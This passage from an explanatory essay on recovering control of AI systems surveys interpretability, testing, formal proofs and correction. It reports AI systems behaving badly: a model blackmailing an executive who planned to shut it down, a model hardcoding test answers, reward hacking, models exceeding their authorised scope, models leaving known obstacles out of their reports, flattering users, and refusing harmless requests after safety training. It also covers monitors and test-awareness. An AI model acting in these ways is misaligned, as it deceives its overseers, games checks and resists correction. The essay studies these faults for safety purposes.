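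Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It gave the model many varied openings of plain text to continue, outside the usual conversation format, and the continuations often revealed the behaviour.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. On the versions easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On versions with stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3 per cent overall, partly because the altered model often confessed to faults it did not have. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but with one the investigator discovered a version's bias against AI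 regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using conversation alone.

Sometimes the tool found the evidence but the investigator missed its meaning. One version cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have done better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than those that develop during ordinary training.

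### A feature behind emergent misalignment

Inspection has worked better when researchers already knew what was wrong. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why training a model on insecure code or other bad answers can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. They worked at OpenAI and could examine GPT-4o's internals.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared the features' activity before and after the bad training, using 44 questions likely to draw out misaligned answers. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, strengthened each one in the original model to see its effect, and selected the ten with the greatest control over misalignment.

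The most effective feature was the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour. It was active in every emergently misaligned model examined, and it sometimes indicated a problem before tests of the models' answers did.

This partly explains how a narrow lesson can spread. The autoencoder had learned its features from pre-training text, so the bad training seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model could already represent. But the method worked only because the researchers already knew what fault to look for. They needed the 44 questions and a definition of a bad answer to pick ten features out of 2.1 million. Developers can now monitor the toxic persona feature in later training, which helps against this fault but may not help against others.

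### The reasoning a model writes out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it without special tools. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini after rewarding it for bad answers, and found that the model sometimes described taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

Written reasoning helps only if the answer depends on it. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Haiku worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Someone reading only the text would have seen an ordinary calculation. Developers also cannot rely on the text to stay informative. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

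### Words a model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that are active in a model although it has not written them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, relies on the same white-box access that lets trainers work backwards from an output to the weights. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at that point in the text and at every later point. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

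J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J converts them into the form used by the final layer. The model's last step then turns them into a score for every word. The result is a ranked list of the words that these activations generally make the model more likely to write, now or later.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a test of whether these words affect Claude's answers. The researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens revealed the word "spider", among others, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated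 some of the findings on an open model.

The lens also gives reason to doubt some reassuring test results. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a test scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the patterns for words that indicate a test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The altered model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and refused in the rest, usually on ethical grounds. So the model's good behaviour had depended partly, but not entirely, on recognising the test.

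In another experiment, the lens revealed a fault that ordinary answers did not show. The researchers gave the reward-hacking model made by MacDiarmid and colleagues 40 everyday coding requests, including one for a function that checks credit card numbers. At the start of the model's replies, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which almost never appeared in a comparison model without the bad training. This is good evidence that a fault can leave traces before it affects an answer. However, someone who did not already suspect deception might not have noticed these traces, since the researchers counted words from a list they had drawn up for the purpose.

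The lens shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. More worryingly, the model can use practised skills without them. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude identified the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A bad habit that training had made automatic might bypass the patterns too. This is one reason the researchers do not claim that monitoring the patterns is enough.

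They also used their findings to change a model. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections based on Anthropic's constitution, but not on better behaviour in the tasks themselves. On a test in which an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report on its work, the dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the patterns for ethical words that this training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22. Looking inside the model helped to show why the correction had worked, which the trainers could not have learned from the scores alone.

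### When simpler tools do as well

A complex method for looking inside a model is worth using only if it works better than a simpler one. A linear probe, which is one of the simpler methods, is essentially the two-weight spam filter, except that it takes activations as inputs instead of words and detects a property such as harmful intent instead of spam.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages when those messages differed from the training examples. Partly because of this, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. It later shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to more modest goals. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match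 autoencoders in tasks such as spotting misleading patterns in data, though they did not rule out that autoencoders are useful elsewhere.

These results concern one tool, and they are partly good news for control, because probes work well and take little compute. But a probe has to learn from labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the property it detects. Autoencoders were meant to reveal properties nobody had thought of, and good substitutes are hardest to find for that purpose. Like autoencoders, the Jacobian lens needs no labels, but a person still has to notice which of the words it lists are worrying.

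### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users may not know which. Lindsey and colleagues' replacement model, for example, leaves part of Haiku's activity unexplained.

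Rudin also denied that readable models must usually be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age or medical history. One of her examples was a short list of rules for predicting whether someone would be arrested again. It used only age, sex and previous offences, yet it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts had used. Caruana's readable pneumonia model supports her view.

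Nobody knows how to build a readable model for open-ended language tasks, so developers have no readable alternative for them. A doctor can inspect one graph for each of 46 facts about a patient, but a word has no fixed score that would work in every sentence. Rudin's argument still applies to many decisions for which people might now use a language model out of convenience. A hospital that used one to judge pneumonia risk from the same 46 facts would be choosing an opaque model when a readable one was available.

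### Explanation, warning or guarantee

How much control people can recover by inspecting a machine depends on what they need from the inspection. The least demanding need is an explanation of a past output. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, it usually gives the overall picture within one or two hours, though tests take longer. That would be fast enough for an accident inquiry, and much faster than the search for the Therac-25's faults, but far too slow to stop a machine that acts in seconds. By Chin and colleagues' definition, an explanation adds to control only if it helps people predict or correct what the machine does next.

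A warning can prevent harm only if it arrives in time. The Jacobian lens is promising here because, once the researchers have calculated J, reading a layer takes a single matrix multiplication, so a computer could check every output as the model produces it. But when harmful outputs are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 100 outputs in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless outputs, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. People could still use the monitor to choose which outputs to examine, but they could not let it block everything it flagged.

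A scan that finds nothing can also reassure people too much. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that a scan would find such an aim 25 per cent of the time. After a clean scan, the chance is still about 7.7 per cent. If the scan could find 95 per cent of such aims, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 0.6 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their own method found no problems, that would be only "a very modest update" against the idea that a model is dangerous.

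Warnings may also stop being useful if developers train models to avoid triggering them. Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden examination and being very hesitant to train on its results, because a model trained on them may learn to pass the scan while keeping the fault. Developers who follow this advice give up one of the easiest ways to use what they find.

A guarantee requires much more than either. Hillis had one for his sorting networks, and AECL had one for the repaired counter in the Therac-25. For a large language model, people would have to show that no combination of its weights could produce the harm on any input, even through mechanisms their instruments do not detect. Nobody can do this yet. If a job needs a guarantee, the system's designers have to get it from something outside the model, such as hardware locks.

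## Whether testing can recover control

People trust many things they cannot explain because those things have worked often enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs to argue that hospitals should not reject an accurate learned system merely because nobody can explain its outputs.

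London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people know the relevant causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Doctors rarely know that much, and a plausible explanation can mislead them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations because they believed that removing more of the breast would make cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually refuted that theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most had a theory behind them. In a field like medicine, careful testing gives better grounds for trust than understanding does.

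Under his proposal, regulators would limit each system to the tasks on which it had passed its tests, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers would look for circumstances in which the system stops working, compare it with normal care in trials on new patients, and keep checking it after hospitals adopted it.

London also reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana and colleagues. The models that rated asthma patients as low risk correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but the hospitals wanted to know whom they could safely send home. London concludes that a system should be tested on the exact decision people will make with it, and that the case doesn't justify demanding a readable model. He is right that such a trial would have exposed the fault, but it would have done so by sending asthma patients home, unless its designers already knew to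 protect them. The researchers had learned about the asthma problem from rules they could read.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a related case in 2018 for computer simulations whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. They argued that scientists can trust a result if a reliable process produced it, and they named four grounds for thinking a process reliable: checks on the program and its results, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Learned systems can have all four to some degree, but the first is harder to get. Scientists can check a simulation's code against written equations, but there are no such equations for a language model's weights, so its makers depend more on testing it.

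If testing can establish reliability, it can restore control as Chin and colleagues define it, even without an explanation. How much reliability a test can establish depends partly on arithmetic.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers try it on n cases drawn at random from those uses. The chance that it passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the testers see no failures, they can rule out any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

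After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could therefore be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures, which might be acceptable for a spam filter that misfiles messages but not for a machine that gives cancer patients overdoses of radiation. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to tell. To bring the limit down to one failure in 100 million uses, the testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

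Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Road crashes in the United States had caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, their makers would have to drive them without a single death for

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

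A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died during the test, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles. If the makers changed the software in the meantime, the miles already driven would, strictly speaking, be evidence about the old version. Developers of language models have the same problem whenever they update a model.

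The tests can also prove less than their number suggests, because the rule holds only if each test is an independent random draw. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations, each worded in 100 ways, and the wording never affects the outcome. The testers then have only 100 independent results, so the limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a model will pass by luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which fails at the highest rate that the tests would allow, and releases the first one that passes. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. Developers who alternate between training and testing until the results look good run a similar risk, unless they keep some tests back until the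 end.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

The rule of three also assumes that each kind of case is as likely to come up in use as in testing. Suppose the system always fails on one kind of case, which makes up 1 in 100,000. There is about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 random tests will include no such case. If use resembles the tests, the system will fail only about once in 100,000 uses, which hardly matters. But an opponent who discovers that kind of case can present it repeatedly, and the system will fail every time.

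This happened to KataGo, a freely available program that plays Go better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained other programs solely to beat it. The best of these programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though they did not play Go well and human amateurs could easily beat them.

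Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The most successful attack led KataGo to join its stones into a ring and then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. In one game, the ring still had several empty points beside it at move 189, but it could no longer escape.

People can learn the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, while each searched 100,000 positions. Even top professionals cannot normally beat the programs at that setting. The same researcher won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo, then the strongest program available on one online Go server.

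KataGo's earlier victories were good evidence of how it would do against opponents who tried to play well, but they were almost no help in predicting how it would do against opponents who played strangely on purpose. Similarly, nobody could have used a list of replies from Turing's unpredictable program to predict its next one.

Retraining on the attacks did not fully solve the problem either. KataGo's developer first added positions from the ring attack to the program's training, and in February 2024 he added positions from two newer attacks, one of which tricked KataGo into giving away two stones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then gave an older attacker further training against the repaired program. It learned to use a larger, oblong ring and won 56 per cent of its games, even with KataGo searching through 65,536 positions. The attacks usually work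 less well when KataGo searches more. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network, but newly trained attackers beat both defences.

The repair helped, since the new attacker beat the repaired KataGo less often than the original attacker had beaten a program not trained on attacks. The researchers think this training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But a developer who tested the repaired KataGo only against known attacks would have thought it much safer than it was.

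A Go program should be easier to test than most systems. The rules of Go never change and nobody disputes who has won, whereas a chatbot's users can type anything and people may disagree about whether an answer was a failure. But the attackers needed many practice games against KataGo, and many systems have no opponent willing to make that effort. Most of the drugs in London's argument have no such opponent either. Antibiotics are an exception, because bacteria can evolve resistance and make a thoroughly tested antibiotic useless.

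### An update that passed its tests

A test can also mislead its makers when nobody is attacking the system. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

In its account of the failure, OpenAI wrote that the update had done well in its usual tests before release, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk, and the company trusted the good results over the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

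OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the trial with users measured whether people liked the answers, which is close to what the new reward measured. If people like flattery, adding a million users to the trial would only have made the company more confident that the new version was popular. Marks had worried about a machine that learns to value pressed buttons over happy people. The GPT-4o update had a mild version of that fault, which a trial based on users' approval could not detect.

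The testers who disliked the model's manner were right, though they had no numbers to set against the good results. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over such behaviour even when the evidence was a matter of judgement. These changes should help with flattery, but they will help with the next unexpected trait only if somebody notices it and the company takes that person's impression seriously.

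### A release that testing stopped

Testing did stop a release in 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human help that it had planned to launch in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what it was authorised to do and in how it told users about its work. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

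OpenAI already had ways to measure both faults. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, leaves a planted temptation alone, and deceives users about code or when a search tool is broken. The company also simulated its own staff's use of Codex to forecast misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that one such simulation covered more than 54,000 internal tasks, and concluded that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

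Tasks drawn from real work are more likely than invented scenarios to resemble later use, but they cannot show that a serious failure is extremely rare. If a model had completed all 54,000 tasks without a fault, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. OpenAI's staff may also use Codex differently than customers do.

But to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, the company only had to find that it was worse than the previous model. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Comparing two models in this way takes far fewer tests than proving that failures are extremely rare. If the share of tasks in which a model exceeds its authority rises from 1 to 2 per cent, about 2,300 tests of each model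 will reveal the difference four times out of five. Testing is therefore much better at detecting an increase in a common fault than at ruling out a rare disaster.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports Jain's remark that the model also showed less "model laziness", including the tendency to give up when a task became hard. This improvement and the faults may be connected, because a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle has more chances to go beyond what its user allowed. Jain spoke of a trade-off in safety work, but OpenAI has not shown that one caused the other.

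Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November and presented it as its most capable model for complex professional work. The company had paused training of its most capable systems shortly before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

The successor had not fully overcome the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as writing that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Such a report may lead a user to believe that a task went more smoothly than it did. A lack of honesty in reporting was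 one of the two faults Jain had found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI may have judged this fault small enough to tolerate, and every released model has some faults. But the company chooses the tests, sets the standard and earns money when a model passes. Without published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short or how much better its successor is.

According to thezvi, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the models take on harder work and the tests probably become more misleading. Some models recognise when they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, so good scores may overstate how well a model behaves in use. A bad score is still informative, because a model that performs badly in a test has a fault whether or not it recognised the test. OpenAI therefore had good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

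### Using some tests to predict others

Developers want short, cheap tests that predict how a model will behave in long tasks where mistakes would be dangerous. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such predictions for 13 language models. They used 29 tasks to measure whether a model pursues aims that conflict with people's, whether it is capable of serious harm, and whether it can avoid detection. They then multiplied the three scores.

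Multiplying the scores keeps the product low if any one of them is low. A model with scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.04, while a model with 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.24. This fits what Huang and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two models of similar ability. Gemini failed more often in simulated tasks, and the two models differed mainly in avoiding detection.

The simulations consisted of 20 scenarios with 20 cases each. The researchers counted a case as a failure only if the model completed a harmful plan and another model reviewing its actions missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the combined test score and the failure rate was 0.84 for the average rate and 0.57 for individual scenarios. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so the score accounted for about 71 per cent of the differences in average failure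 rates but only about 32 per cent in individual scenarios. The tests were better at identifying risky models than at predicting when a given model would fail.

Thirteen models are also a small sample. By the usual formula, the true correlation could be from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the uncertainty is probably greater because five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The 20 cases in each scenario differ only in surface details, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent tests would. And since the researchers compared tests with simulations, the correlation is not direct evidence about real use. The result is still encouraging for people who want to regain foresight, because some of the differences between models carry over from simple tests to more complicated ones. Someone needs to record predictions from such tests before a model's release and compare them with what happens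 afterwards.

### What a proof could add

Hillis could test his sorting networks on every list of 0s and 1s, so he did not have to assume anything about which lists people would sort. When there are too many cases to list, mathematics can sometimes cover them all together. Suppose one artificial neuron computes

y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Then 2x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and 2x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.1. So y can never exceed 1.1. Two lines of arithmetic have settled infinitely many cases, which no number of random tests could do.

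A computer can carry such ranges from one layer of a network to the next, but they tend to become too wide. For example, if two neurons always output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a calculation that uses only their ranges has to allow for any difference from −1 to 1. If every layer doubled the width of the ranges, 30 layers would widen them about a billionfold, and the final limit would be useless. More careful methods track how neurons depend on one another, but they need much more computation.

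In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one of these more careful methods on networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They could prove, for example, how a network would respond to any distant and much slower aircraft within a given range of positions and speeds. Each network had only 300 neurons in its hidden layers and took five numbers as input. A large language model has billions of parameters and takes text as input, and it is often unclear what we would want to prove about it.

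*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out what a proof of safety would require. It starts with a safety specification, which states what must not happen, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier must then show that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. The result may be a strict proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, though it can leave out the rest, and it should err on the side of caution where possible.

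For a radiation therapy machine, the world model would describe how the magnets and filters determine the dose, and the specification would set a maximum. A verifier could then check every combination of settings. If a neural network planned the treatment, engineers could put a small program between the network and the beam to reject unsafe settings, much as the Therac-20's hardware locks did. They would have to prove that this program works, but not anything about the network.

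The guarantee would cover only what is in the specification. A machine that never switched on its beam would satisfy a maximum dose limit, and patients would die of untreated cancer. The engineers could add a minimum dose, but it is much less clear what OpenAI could have specified for GPT-4o. A rule that a chatbot may agree with users only when they are right would require a way to tell whether they are right about anything they might discuss.

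A faulty world model can be just as serious. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors. Thompson's evolved circuit would have been an even harder case, because a proof based on the chip's official diagram would have led to the false conclusion that the unconnected cells could not affect the output. No verifier can correct an omission like that, because it checks the system only against the model.

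The rules of Go are a perfect world model, and winning is a clear specification. Even so, nobody can prove that KataGo will always find a winning move when there is one, because a full-sized board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and nobody knows a shortcut for checking them. Chatbot developers have no such shortcut either, and they also lack an adequate specification and model of the world.

Progress since 2024 has mostly been in producing proofs, and AI systems now do much of that work. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested whether language models could write programs and prove that the programs met a given specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in the language Dafny and 27 per cent of those in Lean, another language. In November 2026 thezvi mentioned a claimed Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem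 in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a Lean proof, but people still have to check that the statement it proves is the one they meant.

These advances help more with programs that AI systems write than with the AI systems themselves. Sumner could not read every line when Claude translated Bun into Rust, so he relied on a test suite with a million assertions. If he had written a precise specification for part of Bun, Claude might have supplied the code with a proof that it met the specification, and he could have read the specification instead of the code. The proof would cover every input, which even a million tests cannot do. Writing the specification would then be the hard part, because the proof would not reveal any requirement he had left out.

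## Whether errors can be corrected in time

A person who can't foresee or explain what a machine will do may still control it by noticing its errors and changing it. Barnett and colleagues based much of their optimism on this. But the correction has to come before serious harm. Chin and colleagues list late signals, badly timed interventions and too little time to react among the ways people lose control.

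How much a faulty machine does before people stop it depends on its speed and on three delays:

faulty acts = acts per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to make the change)

Suppose a machine sends 1,000 wrong bills a day, and its owners take ten days to notice, two to decide what to do and two to repair it. It will send 14,000 wrong bills. An instant repair would prevent only 2,000 of them, whereas noticing after one day would prevent 9,000.

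When the fault is in a line of code, a programmer can change that line, find which other parts of the program depend on it, and sometimes prove that the fault cannot return, as AECL could with the Therac-25's counter. People who teach machines can correct them in several other ways, but none works quite like this.

### Going back to an earlier version

The quickest fix is usually to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. The company did not need to understand either version, because it had saved the old weights and knew roughly how they behaved. But going back also removes whatever the update improved, and it works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. When OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins too often, going back one model would not have solved the problem, because the habit had grown over several releases.

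A programmer can often undo one old change and keep the later ones. Trainers cannot do this as easily, because each step of training depends on the weights left by earlier steps. In the two-weight filter, a spam message containing both words raised each weight to 0.5, and an innocent message containing only "click" then lowered that word's weight to −0.12. If someone later decides that the first message should not have been in the training mail, subtracting the 0.5 it added leaves "click" at −0.62. But a filter that had never been trained on the first message would have ended at −0.5, because it would have made a smaller error on the second. One step is easy to recalculate, but a large model goes through a great many, and the only sure way to remove the effect of an early example exactly is to repeat all the training that followed, without that example.

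### Training the fault away

Further training keeps more of what a model has learned, but it may not fix the fault, as KataGo's developer found. It can also damage other abilities that depend on the same weights, and it takes a lot of researchers' time. Some now hope to save that time by giving the work to AI. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced faults such as flattery and political bias with very little human help.

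Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a much larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, and matched each with a small open model that had it. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The copies read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The rules barred them from using the test questions or having the model imitate a stronger one.

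The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five tests, which penalises uneven repairs. With two tests, closing 80 per cent of the gap on one and 20 per cent on the other counts as 40 per cent, and the result is zero if the model makes no progress on one of them.

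The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap. They also improved results for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the human proposals closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent. This compares the average human proposal with the best of more than 150 attempts by agents, and the agents' best method did only about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The people also could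 not see their scores and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that agents can try many repairs cheaply, at about $4 an hour, than that they have better ideas.

It is harder to tell whether the repairs caused damage elsewhere. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but this check was coarse. If a model answers 60 per cent of the 300 knowledge questions correctly, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. The researchers rejected a method only if the whole range after training lay below the range before it, so a method could lower the score by about 10 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may also have harmed abilities they did not measure.

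In a further experiment, the researchers looked for more kinds of damage. Teams of agents spent a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. Repairing one kind rarely made another much worse. The main damage was that the models began to refuse harmless requests, which happened in 69 of the 73 attempts that the researchers rejected for the first model. The best rejected attempt scored 48 and the best accepted one scored 22, so the repairs would have looked far better if nobody had tested for needless refusals. The four highest-scoring attempts on the second model also made it worse at school arithmetic.

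When the agents had only one test to improve, their repairs generally didn't carry over to other tests. Three teams each worked on a single test of whether people could trick a model into giving harmful answers. Their best methods improved the result on that test, but the average change on three other tests was close to zero.

All this depends on a good measure of the fault. Faster repair is not much help when nobody has measured a fault, or even noticed it. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that automated safety research will contain systematic errors, and that these will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing faults with public tests. Repairing such faults may now take only days, even in a large model. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about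 60 hours on an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

### Containing a fault without curing it

People can also leave the weights alone and put ordinary software around the model. A filter, for example, checks each output and blocks those that match a description of the fault. Engineers can read, change or remove a simple filter, and the model keeps its abilities because its weights stay the same. This is quite close to correcting a line of code, except that the model still has the fault. Blocking the word "goblin" would have hidden OpenAI's unwanted goblins, but it would also have hidden those that belonged in fairy tales and missed the ogres and pigeons. A filter for flattery would probably have to be a learned system, with faults of its own.

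People can limit what a machine may do while knowing even less about a fault. A bank can cap the payments a program makes in an hour without knowing why the program might overpay. The cap reduces the number of faulty payments per day, so it protects customers even before anyone notices a problem. Engineers can also trace its effects, since it is an ordinary rule. But limits make a machine less useful. For example, cutting off a research assistant's internet access leaves it able to do little harm online but also stops it from looking anything up.

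Withdrawing a machine stops all its faults, including those nobody has found, but it also stops everything the machine does well. Programmers can sometimes switch off one faulty function and leave the rest of a program running, which is much harder to do with one behavior of a large network. Withdrawal does not undo what the machine has already done. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

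### A company that kept buying houses

The American property company Zillow is an example of how much can happen before an error is corrected. It bought, renovated and resold houses, relying on an algorithm to forecast what each would sell for some months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. Zillow could fully check a forecast only when it sold the house. If that took three months, it would buy more than 9,000 other houses in the meantime at that quarter's rate.

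The forecasts proved too high as the market cooled. In mid-October Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business because it could not predict prices accurately enough. It also wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million. Zillow still owned about 9,800 houses and had contracts to buy roughly 8,200 more, so its losses continued after it stopped using the algorithm.

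The algorithm was only part of the problem. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers who wanted to catch up with a competitor, Opendoor, had raised offers and left pricing staff less room to overrule the algorithm. Opendoor also used algorithms to price houses, but its staff supervised them more closely, and it made a gross profit of about $200 million in the same quarter. Supervision probably helped, although Opendoor also had more experience of the business. Supervision did not protect the company when interest rates rose and the market turned in 2022, and it lost more than $900 million in a single quarter.

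### How long discovery took in 2026

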